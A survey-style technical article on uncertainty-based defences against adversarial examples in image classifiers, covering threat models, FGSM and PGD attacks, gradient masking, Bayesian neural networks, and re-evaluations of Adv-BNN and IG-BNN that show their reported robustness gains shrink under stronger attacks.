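# Uncertainty-based defences against adversarial examples: variational, sampling and propagation approaches

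## Adversarial examples, threat models and predictive uncertainty

Uncertainty-based defences try to protect neural networks against adversarial examples by estimating how uncertain the networks' predictions are. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. For example, a change too small for a person to notice can make a model classify a photograph of a frog as a truck. Researchers first described the effect in deep networks in 2013, and they have been proposing defences and breaking one another's since.

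An ordinary, deterministic network has one fixed value for each of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and turns an image into one list of class probabilities. An uncertainty-based defence replaces the single set of weights, or the single output, with a probability distribution. Ideally, an attacked image still gets the correct label because the errors of many networks average out. If not, the answer should be uncertain enough that a person or program can refuse to act on it. How well this works depends heavily on what the attacker knows and is allowed to do.

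### What the attacker may do

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and is allowed to change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as part of the defence, because without one, either no experiment could refute the defence or almost any could.

The usual goal is any wrong label at all, though some attackers want a particular one, such as "harmless" for a malicious file. As for what the attacker may change, most work allows only small changes to the input. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed, measured in a stated norm:

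$$\|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon .$$

Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, an attacker may change every pixel value, but none by more than $\varepsilon$. The $\ell_2$ norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot. A common test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. A robustness figure is hard to interpret without its norm and $\varepsilon$. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers do not respect such limits, but they defend the convention by arguing that a model that fails under these narrow rules will almost certainly fail under looser ones.

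Weight distributions complicate the definition of what an attacker knows. A black-box attacker cannot inspect the model and may only be able to query it or attack a substitute. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including the weight distribution if the weights are random. This attacker can draw as many samples from the distribution as they like, but cannot predict which sample the defender will draw next. Carlini and colleagues let the defender keep that sample secret because, like a cryptographic key, the defender can replace it at will and nobody can extract it by querying the model, but they do not let the defender keep the method secret.

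### Finding an adversarial example

Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss of a network with weights $\theta$ on an image $x$ whose true label is $y$. This loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the true class. Training changes $\theta$ to lower the loss on fixed images, while an attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and changes $x$ to raise it.

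The cheapest way is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The attack moves every pixel value by the full $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss. This works because small effects add up. If a unit in the network takes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs and the weights have average size $m$, the attack can shift that sum by $\varepsilon m n$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with $m = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 8/255$ the shift is about 0.96. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out and shift the sum by around 0.02.

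On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used this attack with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on a scale from 0 to 1. Their network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Uncertainty-based defences aim to lower this confidence.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. Each step of size $\alpha$ follows the sign of the gradient at the current point $x^t$, and a projection $\Pi$ then pulls the result back inside the budget:

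$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\,x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $S$ is the set of allowed changes. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the projection clips each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and a careful attacker restarts it several times. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

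The same paper put adversarial training, meaning training on inputs attacked afresh as training goes on, into the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is an attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. In practice, each training step runs PGD against the current network on a batch of images, then updates the weights on the attacked images instead of the clean ones.

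Results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 show how much adversarial training helps and how much the attacker's knowledge matters. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, but only 45.8% of images under white-box PGD with 20 steps. Accuracy was 64.2% when the attacker had to craft the images on an independently trained copy (with only 7 steps), and 86.0% when the copy had been trained on clean images alone. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly under a stated attack and budget, therefore depends on both the model and the attack. It is also an optimistic estimate, since a better attack can only lower it.

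### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients mislead gradient-based attacks although adversarial examples still exist. For example, a network may give the true class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. The loss and its gradient are then zero, so FGSM leaves the image unchanged, even though an adversarial example may still exist within the perturbation budget.

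Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, identified three ways a defence's design can mask its gradients. The defence may include a step with no usable derivative. Its computation may be so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Or it may be random, as in a network that samples its weights, so that the gradient from a single draw is a poor guide to the average behaviour. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference that had been presented as secure against white-box attack. Seven relied on masking, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. Adversarial training, one of the two that did not rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

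Testers can look for several signs of gradient masking. A one-step attack may succeed more often than PGD, or a black-box attack more often than a white-box one, which should not happen if the white-box attack uses its extra knowledge properly. Random search may find adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks missed. Raising the perturbation budget may not raise the success rate, or the rate may stay below 100% even with an unlimited budget, which would let the attacker replace the whole image.

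The remedy is an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. Carlini and colleagues consider non-adaptive attacks of very limited use as evidence, because existing attacks and their settings were developed around existing defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes adaptive attacks on thirteen defences, each designed after a search of the defence's paper and source code for possible weak points.

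Defences can be compared using RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defended models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. In April 2026, its best result on CIFAR-10 at the $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 was 73.71% robust accuracy, with 93.68% clean accuracy. The model is a large deterministic network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first. A network with standard training has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy.

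Adaptive attacks matter even here: the runner-up scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but an attack adapted to its extra processing step lowers this to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares the leaderboard's models with undefended ones, uses the AutoAttack figure and so names this model the most robust. The average over the 98 defended models in that comparison is much lower, at 53.44%. Their robustness also comes with lower accuracy on clean images, on average 7.6 percentage points below that of an undefended network of the same or a similar design.

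Perfect robustness is probably unattainable at this perturbation budget. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites scaling studies in which robust accuracy levels off near 90%, partly because some attacked images fool people too. Still, if a modest Bayesian network is reported to reach 80% robust accuracy at 8/255, it is much more likely that the attack was weak than that the network outperforms every other defence.

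### From one network to many

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of single values. One starts from a prior $p(w)$, a distribution chosen before any training. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the distribution after the training data $D$ have been taken into account:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)} .$$

Weights that explain the data well get more of the probability, and usually very many different settings explain it about equally well. To classify a new image, one averages the class probabilities over all of them. The result is the predictive distribution:

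$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw .$$

Neither the posterior nor this integral can be computed exactly for a network of useful size, so every practical method replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(w)$ and commonly approximates the integral by averaging over a few dozen samples from $q(w)$.

The averaged prediction has an entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes are level. This is the total uncertainty. It splits exactly into two parts, as Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, set out:

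$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_q[p(y \mid x, w)]\big)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[H(p(y \mid x, w))\big]}_{\text{expected entropy}} \;+\; \underbrace{I(y; w)}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

The expected entropy is how unsure the individual networks are, on average. The remainder of the predictive entropy is the mutual information between the label and the weights, or how much one would learn about the label by finding out which network is right. This is the epistemic uncertainty, which comes from disagreement among plausible networks. An example with two networks and two classes shows the split. Each pair of probabilities below lists the true class first, and entropies are in nats (natural logarithms).

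| Network A | Network B | Average | Total | Expected entropy | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.02, 0.98) | (0.04, 0.96) | (0.03, 0.97) | 0.135 | 0.133 | 0.002 |

The top two rows have the same total uncertainty for opposite reasons. In the first, two confident networks contradict each other, whereas in the second both are unsure and do not disagree. Epistemic uncertainty measures disagreement between the networks, not error. The bottom row is the dangerous case because both networks are wrong but agree, and neither measure gives much warning.

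In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out that the split of predictive uncertainty into noise and ignorance is a modelling convention. The same variation in the data can count as noise under one class of models and as ignorance under another.

### Using the uncertainty, and checking it

In selective prediction, a system returns a label if the total uncertainty of an input is at most a threshold $\tau$, and abstains otherwise. With $\tau = 0.3$ nats, a system would abstain on the first two rows of the table and return a wrong label on the third. The right threshold depends on the application, so Feng and colleagues measure accuracy over a range of thresholds. Abstaining makes a system less useful, and an attacker can exploit this by making it refuse valid inputs.

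Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. Among all the answers that a calibrated network gives with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, for which Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, give this formula:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\big|\,\mathrm{ob}(B_s) - \mathrm{ex}(B_s)\,\big| .$$

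One sorts the $N$ test inputs into $S$ bins by confidence. For each bin $B_s$, $\mathrm{ob}$ is the share of correct answers and $\mathrm{ex}$ is the bin's midpoint confidence (many papers use the bin's average confidence instead). Suppose 600 of 1,000 images fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0 and the network gets 90% of them right, a gap of 0.05. The other 400 fall between 0.6 and 0.7, and it gets half of them right, a gap of 0.15. The error is $0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.15 = 0.09$.

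A low calibration error does not make a network good at selective prediction. A network that is right 75% of the time and gives every answer with 75% confidence has zero calibration error, but its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Calibration on clean images also does not carry over to attacked ones, because the attacker picks inputs on which the network's accuracy does not match its confidence.

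### Attacking an average

A white-box attacker facing many networks has to decide what to maximise. One could compute the loss of each sampled network and maximise the average of those losses. Or one could average the predictions first and maximise the loss of the result:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; L\big(\mathbb{E}_q[\,p(\cdot \mid x+\delta, w)\,],\, y\big).$$

Maximising the average of the networks' losses and maximising the loss of their averaged prediction can select different images. Suppose there are two classes and two networks, and the attacker chooses between two perturbations. Under the first, the networks give the true class probabilities of 0.98 and 0.04, so their losses are 0.02 and 3.22, and the average loss is 1.62. Under the second, both networks give it 0.4, and the average loss is 0.92. An attacker who maximises the average loss therefore chooses the first. But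 the defender uses the averaged prediction, which gives the true class 0.51 under the first perturbation, so the image is still classified correctly. Under the second, it gives the true class 0.4, and the attack succeeds. The loss of the averaged prediction is 0.67 for the first perturbation and 0.92 for the second, so maximising it selects the successful attack.

An attack that averages the networks' log losses divides the gradient of each network's true-class probability by that probability, so a network already at 0.04 gets about 24 times the weight of one still at 0.98, which the attack has yet to fool. If the attack instead takes the loss of the averaged probability, it weights these gradients equally. Feng and colleagues therefore call averaging gradients the weaker attack for convex losses, and note that some published evaluations use it.

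The attacker cannot average over infinitely many networks, so each step of the attack uses a finite sample. Athalye and colleagues handle randomised defences by estimating the expectation from samples at every gradient step, a technique called expectation over transformation. If a tester draws only one network per step, the defence may appear robust only because the gradient is noisy.

### Three labels and two questions

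The labels "variational", "sampling" and "propagation" refer to two separate choices, both how to obtain the weight distribution and how to carry it through to the output. People in the field use them as if they named three rival families of methods.

Variational inference approximates the posterior by optimisation. It starts with a simple distribution, typically an independent Gaussian for each weight, and adjusts it to lie close to the posterior by maximising an objective called the evidence lower bound. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo doesn't assume a simple form. It generates a long chain of networks that, if run long enough, behaves like a set of draws from the exact posterior, but it is far too slow for large networks. Dropout sampling needs the least computation of these methods. It switches off units at random at test time, as many networks already do during training, so each pass through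 the network uses a different set of weights.

Given a distribution over network weights, one can sample networks from it and average their outputs. Moment propagation avoids sampling by computing the mean and covariance of each layer's output from those of the previous layer, so a single pass gives both a prediction and its spread. Bound propagation computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on each layer's output, which can support a proof about every input within a perturbation budget.

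| How one obtains the distribution | How it reaches the output | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fitted by variational inference | Draw networks and average | Variational |
| Dropout at test time | Draw networks and average | Sampling, sometimes variational |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Draw networks and average | Sampling |
| Gaussian fitted by variational inference | Moment propagation | Propagation, or variational |
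| Any of these | Bound propagation | Propagation |

One method can belong to two families. Feng and colleagues list dropout among the variational methods because it can be interpreted as fitting a particular simple distribution, though at test time it works by sampling. Gillis and Trappenberg make a similar distinction, and give examples in which the same Gaussian over the last layer's weights is used either for sampling or for a closed-form calculation. They add that a closed-form method provides only its built-in measure of uncertainty unless one also samples from it. The variance from a moment-propagating network and the mutual information from a sampled one are therefore different quantities, even when both are called uncertainty.

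Whether a defence samples networks or propagates moments also matters to the attacker. Sampling makes the gradient noisy, which the attacker can correct by averaging carefully over samples. Moment propagation is deterministic at test time, so plain PGD applies, though the gradients can still vanish.

### Why it might work

The argument that predictive uncertainty should stop an attacker depends on four premises: attacked inputs lie away from the training data; plausible networks, meaning those that fit the training data about equally well, disagree on these inputs; the approximation preserves that disagreement; and the attacker cannot remove it. If any premise fails, the classifier can be both wrong and confident on an attacked image.

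Much of the early work on detection drew on the intuition that attacked inputs lie away from the data. Since an attacked image is by construction within $\varepsilon$ of a natural one, "away" has to mean in directions along which natural images hardly vary. An experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues gives this picture some support. They followed an MNIST digit along the direction of the FGSM attack and found the correct label only in a thin band around the original, with stable wrong labels over a wide range beyond it.

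Disagreement between models is a more doubtful signal. In the paper that introduced FGSM, Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks from different random starts and averaged them. The ensemble's error rate was 91.1% when the attack targeted all twelve networks and 87.9% when it targeted only one. When a deep network and a much simpler linear classifier both misclassified an attacked digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The paper's proposed explanation is that networks trained in the usual way all resemble one linear classifier and so share its weak directions. Twelve networks are not a posterior, and $\varepsilon = 0.25$ is a large budget, but the results are a practical example of the case in the bottom row of the first table.

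One model in the paper, a radial basis function network, does behave as the argument requires. It responds only to inputs near points it has learned. It misclassified 55.4% of attacked digits, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. However, such networks generalise poorly, and attempts to build deep versions that resisted attack ended in high training error.

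Even if the exact posterior did contain networks that disagree about attacked inputs, an approximation that takes little compute might miss them. Gillis and Trappenberg report that such approximations often differ substantially from reference posteriors from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They find the strongest uncertainty estimates in methods that combine networks from separate regions of weight space. A Gaussian fitted around one good solution covers only its neighbourhood, where the networks may well be nearly identical.

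Only the last premise concerns the attacker, and a white-box attacker can easily make it fail. With two classes, the attacker doesn't even need to target uncertainty separately. An attack that lowers the averaged probability of the true class to 0.01 leaves a total uncertainty of 0.056 nats, and epistemic uncertainty cannot exceed the total, so little disagreement between the networks can remain. With ten classes, the networks could still disagree about which wrong label to give, but an attacker who expects a threshold on uncertainty can add uncertainty to the attack objective and reduce it too. Ledda and colleagues describe a family of uncertainty attacks that raise or lower the reported uncertainty, with or without changing the label.

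## Adv-BNN: a variational weight distribution trained on attacked images

A white-box attacker can push a whole distribution of networks towards the same wrong answer. *Adv-BNN* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) addresses this by combining variational inference with adversarial training, which fits the distribution to attacked images from the start. Liu, Li and colleagues reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 14 percentage points higher than with adversarial training alone, but about half of that gain disappeared in a later test with a better attack.

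Adv-BNN builds on random self-ensemble, a 2017 defence that adds Gaussian noise to each layer's input features during training and testing, and averages the predictions of several noisy passes. In random self-ensemble, the user sets the noise level by hand. Adv-BNN instead adds noise to the weights, learns a separate noise level for each weight, and trains on attacked images.

### A Gaussian for every weight

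Adv-BNN gives each weight $w_i$ its own mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i = \exp(s_i)$, and treats the weights as independent:

$$q(w) = \prod_i \mathcal{N}\big(w_i;\ \mu_i,\ \sigma_i^2\big).$$

The exponential keeps the standard deviation positive for any value of $s_i$. The independence assumption is called the mean-field approximation. It only doubles the number of parameters, but it cannot represent correlations between weights. Liu and colleagues concede that weights within one convolutional filter seem to be highly correlated, so $q$ may be far from the exact posterior. They accepted this for speed.

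Variational inference looks for the $q$ closest to the posterior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q - \log p]$, which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. One cannot compute this divergence directly, because the posterior contains the intractable evidence $p(D)$. But an identity gets round the problem:

$$\log p(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D \mid w)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w)\big)}_{\text{evidence lower bound}} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w \mid D)\big).$$

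The left side does not depend on $q$, so any change to $q$ that raises the evidence lower bound lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. (It is a lower bound because that divergence is never negative.) The first term of the bound rewards networks that explain the data, and the second penalises departures from the prior.

With a Gaussian prior of mean zero and standard deviation $s_0$, the penalty for each weight has a closed form:

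$$\log\frac{s_0}{\sigma_i} + \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2}{2 s_0^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues set $s_0 = 0.05$, so a weight with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05 incurs no penalty. Moving its mean to 0.1 adds a penalty of 2 nats, while keeping the mean at 0 and narrowing the standard deviation to 0.005 adds 1.8. The objective therefore discourages large weights and precise ones unless they improve the fit enough to offset the penalty.

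The other term, the expected log-likelihood, has no closed form for a neural network, so training estimates it from random draws of the weights. To find out how a draw would change with $\mu$ and $s$, one writes it as

$$w = \mu + \exp(s) \odot z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies element by element. This is reparameterisation. All the randomness is now in $z$, which has no parameters, and ordinary backpropagation works. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $w_i$, this term contributes $g_i$ to the gradient for $\mu_i$ and $g_i \exp(s_i) z_i$ to the gradient for $s_i$. When the noise moves a weight up and that raises the loss, for example, the update narrows the weight's distribution.

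### Putting the attacker into the objective

Adv-BNN changes one thing in the evidence lower bound. It replaces each training image $x_i$ by the worst image within the perturbation budget:

$$\max_{\mu, s}\ \sum_i \ \min_{\|x' - x_i\| \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[\log p(y_i \mid x', w)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w)\big).$$

The minimum is outside the expectation, so the attacker must choose a single altered image to use against the whole weight distribution. This matches an attacker who knows $\mu$ and $s$ but not the next draw of $z$. The worst image cannot have a higher expected log-likelihood than the clean one, so the new objective is an even looser lower bound on the evidence.

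Each training step has four parts:

1. Run ten PGD steps on a batch of images, with newly drawn weights at each step.
2. Keep the attacked images fixed and draw one more set of weights.
3. Compute the cross-entropy on the attacked images and add the divergence from the prior, multiplied by $\alpha/N$, where $N$ is the number of training images.
4. Backpropagate to $\mu$ and $s$, and update both.

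Setting the factor $\alpha$ below 1 weakens the prior. Liu and colleagues used 1 for CIFAR-10 and 1/50 for their other two datasets. Using 1/50 is equivalent to counting every training image fifty times, so it favours a narrower distribution.

Feng and colleagues object that the result is no longer standard Bayesian inference. The identity behind the evidence lower bound holds only for a fixed dataset, but here the attacked images change as $q$ changes. Maximising the new objective therefore doesn't bring $q$ closer to the posterior of the original model. Accuracy may not suffer, but there is no reason to interpret the spread of $q$ as epistemic uncertainty. Liu and colleagues evaluated only accuracy, so their experiments don't show whether Adv-BNN could flag the attacked images it misclassifies.

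### The reported gain

The attacker has white-box access and seeks any wrong label within an $\ell_\infty$ budget. The attacker takes 20 PGD steps to maximise the average loss, drawing one new network at each step, and the defender averages the predictions of 10 to 20 networks. The experiments used CIFAR-10, STL-10 and ImageNet-143. STL-10 has larger images than CIFAR-10 (96 by 96 pixels) but only 5,000 for training, and ImageNet-143 is a subset of ImageNet with 18,073 training images. The STL-10 experiments used a small convolutional network, and the other two datasets used larger VGG networks. The training budget was 8/256 (about 0.031) on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, and 0.01 on ImageNet-143.

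| Dataset | Test budget | Adversarial training | Adv-BNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 80.3% | 79.7% |
| | 0.035 | 31.1% | 45.4% |
| | 0.07 | 10.3% | 18.6% |
| STL-10 | 0 | 63.2% | 59.9% |
| | 0.035 | 27.4% | 37.6% |
| | 0.07 | 7.0% | 21.1% |
| ImageNet-143 | 0 | 48.7% | 47.3% |
| | 0.01 | 23.0% | 39.3% |
| | 0.02 | 7.5% | 24.6% |

The 14-point gain was measured on CIFAR-10 at a distortion of 0.035. Liu and colleagues claim the same margin over random self-ensemble, but their results table has no figures for that comparison.

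Random weights alone did not improve robustness, since a Bayesian network trained on clean images was no more robust than an undefended one. A transfer experiment suggests that the two are vulnerable to nearly the same attacks. Adversarial images crafted on either network reduced the other's accuracy by about 85% as much as a direct attack would. For adversarial training, random self-ensemble and Adv-BNN, the figure was 50 to 60%.

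Why might random weights help once adversarial training is in place? To a first approximation, adversarial training minimises

$$L(w, x, y) + \varepsilon \,\|\nabla_x L(w, x, y)\|,$$

so it makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the training images. Liu and colleagues point out that on a dataset as complex as CIFAR-10, the loss stays very sensitive around test images, and they hoped that random weights would help there. The evidence that they did is the gap between the last two columns of the table, which is meaningful only if the attack was as strong against Adv-BNN as against the deterministic network.

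### Averaging the gradient

Liu and colleagues argued that the noise from drawing a single network per attack step would cancel out over many steps, and found that 1,000 steps did hardly more damage than 20. But PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient and clips the result to the perturbation budget, so the noise does not simply cancel.

Suppose a pixel's gradient is normally distributed across the networks, with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1. A single draw then has the right sign 54% of the time. With steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, the pixel moves back and forth, and its average displacement in the harmful direction levels off at about 2/255. If the attacker averages ten draws before taking the sign, this rises to about 5/255, and with forty draws to about 7/255.

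Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on "Adv-BNN"*, made this correction, testing the released STL-10 model with 150 attack steps and gradients averaged over many draws. Adv-BNN's accuracy fell from 37.6% to 30.3% at 0.035, and from 21.1% to 8.6% at 0.07. Zimmermann also retuned the deterministic baseline, which then reached 30.6% and 10.8%. Training Adv-BNN with averaged gradients gave 31.2% and 13.4%. Zimmermann notes that this small advantage over the retuned baseline may come only from the choice of settings.

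Retuning lowered the baseline's clean accuracy from 63.2% to 53.9%, compared with 59.9% for Adv-BNN. Linear interpolation between the two deterministic networks gives a robust accuracy of about 28.5% at Adv-BNN's clean accuracy. Random weights may therefore have added up to two points of robust accuracy on STL-10, compared with ten in the original results.

Zimmermann could not test the other datasets because of problems in the published code. Doan, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2022) reported the CIFAR-10 figures in *Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk*, averaging gradients over ten networks. Adv-BNN scored 37.7% at 0.035, which reduces the 14-point gain to 6.6 points. At 0.07 it scored 8.1%, below adversarial training's 10.3%.

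Even the 6.6-point gain probably overstates the benefit of random weights. The baseline figures are identical to those of 2018 at every budget, so apparently nobody retuned the baseline, although retuning added three points on STL-10. The attack also averaged the gradients of the networks' separate losses, which is weaker than attacking the averaged prediction. An undefended network has close to zero accuracy at this budget, so adversarial training accounts for about 31 of Adv-BNN's 38 points, and random weights for at most the other seven.

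### A penalty on the weights instead

Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Neural Networks by Spectral Expectation Bound Regularization*, tried to make a Bayesian network robust with a penalty on its weights. The penalty acts on the spectral norm $\|W\|_2$ of each layer's weight matrix, which is the most by which the matrix can stretch any input. For a layer that computes $f(Wx + b)$, Zhang and colleagues prove that a perturbation $\xi$ changes the output, on average over the weight distribution, by at most

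$$\mathbb{E}_W\,\|f_W(x+\xi) - f_W(x)\| \;\le\; \mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\mathbb{E}\,\|W\|_2\;\|\xi\| ,$$

where $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ is the steepest slope of the activation function. Keeping the expected norm small therefore limits the average damage.

The limit is loose for the usual attacks, though. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker who changes all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by the full $\varepsilon = 0.16$ produces a perturbation of Euclidean length 4.48. Even with a spectral norm and slope of 1, a layer's output could then shift by 4.48, and in a deep network the factors for successive layers multiply.

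Feng and colleagues found three faults in the code used to evaluate Adv-BNN. It took the gradient from a single randomly chosen network. It used PGD steps many thousands of times larger than the budget, so every step jumped to the edge of the allowed region. It also applied the softmax function, which turns a network's scores into probabilities, to outputs that were already probabilities. With ten classes, this second softmax reduces a probability of 100% to 23%, which distorts the loss and weakens the attack.

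| MNIST budget | Attack | Original evaluation | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | FGSM | 44.2% | 24.0% |
| 0.16 | PGD, 15 steps | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| 0.3 | FGSM | 25.3% | 8.6% |
| 0.3 | PGD, 15 steps | 3.6% | 0.04% |

Feng and colleagues chose 0.16 because the original paper claimed the largest benefit at that value. The correction removes almost all of that benefit, and PGD accuracy was low even before it. The penalty is used without adversarial training, so unlike Adv-BNN it has no other source of robustness.

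### Networks that disagree

Doan and colleagues kept adversarial training but gave up the Gaussian. They argue that a single Gaussian covers only one region of weight space, so all its networks have similar weaknesses. Their method, IG-BNN, trains ten separate networks, or "particles", with Stein variational gradient descent. Each update moves particle $\theta_i$ by

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta \sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[k(\theta_j, \theta_i)\,\nabla_{\theta_j} L(\theta_j) - \frac{\gamma}{n}\nabla_{\theta_j} k(\theta_j, \theta_i)\Big],$$

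where $\eta$ is the step size and the kernel $k$ is close to 1 for similar networks and close to 0 for distant ones. The first term lowers the loss, with similar networks sharing their gradients. The second pushes similar networks apart, and $\gamma$ sets how hard.

IG-BNN also adds an "information gain" term to the loss on each attacked image $x'$:

$$L(x', y) + \lambda\,\big|\,I(x) - I(x')\,\big| .$$

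Training pushes the epistemic uncertainty $I$ towards the same value on the clean and the attacked image. Ten identical networks would satisfy this trivially because they would not disagree on either image, so the method also needs the repulsion between particles.

| CIFAR-10 budget | Adversarial training | Adv-BNN, averaged gradients | IG-BNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.3% | 79.7% | 83.6% |
| 0.015 | 58.3% | 64.2% | 75.5% |
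| 0.035 | 31.1% | 37.7% | 50.2% |
| 0.07 | 10.3% | 8.1% | 16.9% |

Doan and colleagues measured the contribution of each component on STL-10. At a perturbation size of 0.035, adversarial training with Gaussian weights gave 31.4% accuracy, using ten particles raised this to 36.6%, and adding the information-gain term raised it to 48.2%.

Some of their checks are reassuring. Increasing the number of attack steps beyond 20 made little difference, and a black-box attack by random search left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 78.9% with a perturbation budget of 0.035, so one common sign of gradient masking is absent. Accuracy also stayed above 83% in a test with $\ell_2$ budgets up to 0.07, but this provides no useful evidence because the budgets are too small. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.035 gives an $\ell_2$ length of 1.94.

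A transfer experiment gives more reason for doubt. With a budget of 0.015, an attack on any one particle reduced its accuracy to 0%, while the others still classified most of the images correctly. Doan and colleagues present this as evidence of useful diversity, and it does differ from the result for the ensemble of clean-trained MNIST networks, which shared weaknesses. But an ordinary adversarially trained network keeps 58.3% accuracy at that budget, so each particle is much weaker than the baseline. The robustness of IG-BNN therefore depends on the attacker failing to find one perturbation that works on enough particles at once. The attack in these tests again averaged the gradients of separate losses, so an attack on the averaged prediction could well do better.

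The theorem in the paper's title does not settle the matter either. It bounds the difference between the error rates on attacked and clean images:

$$|R_{\text{adv}} - R| \;\le\; 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\exp\big(r - \lambda\,|I(x) - I(x')|\big)\big],$$

where $r$, which is never positive, measures how well the predictions on the attacked image match those on the clean one. The proof first establishes the bound with $r$ alone. Subtracting a second non-negative quantity can only make the right side larger, so the bound is tightest when $\lambda = 0$, without any information-gain term. The case for that term is therefore the STL-10 experiment, not the theorem.

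The term also works against detection, because a threshold on epistemic uncertainty cannot separate clean from attacked images if the uncertainty is the same on both. Feng and colleagues note that the method, like Adv-BNN, departs from standard Bayesian inference and was evaluated only on accuracy.

Deterministic networks have since done much better. IG-BNN reached 50.2%, while the best model on RobustBench reaches 73.71%. The RobustBench figure was measured at a slightly smaller attack budget, but under all four of AutoAttack's attacks, of which Doan and colleagues used only the random search. Much of the difference comes from larger networks and more training data, so the comparison is weak evidence about random weights themselves. As defences, though, both Adv-BNN and IG-BNN are now out of date.

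### A robust posterior with guarantees, for linear regression

If training on attacked images does not give a Bayesian posterior, what does it give? Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, answer this for a much simpler model. They use generalised Bayesian inference, which allows other losses in place of the negative log-likelihood. Putting in the worst-case loss $\ell_\delta$ under an $\ell_2$ budget $\delta$ defines a "robust posterior":

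$$q_\delta(\theta) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(-\sum_i \ell_\delta(\theta, x_i, y_i)\Big)\, p(\theta).$$

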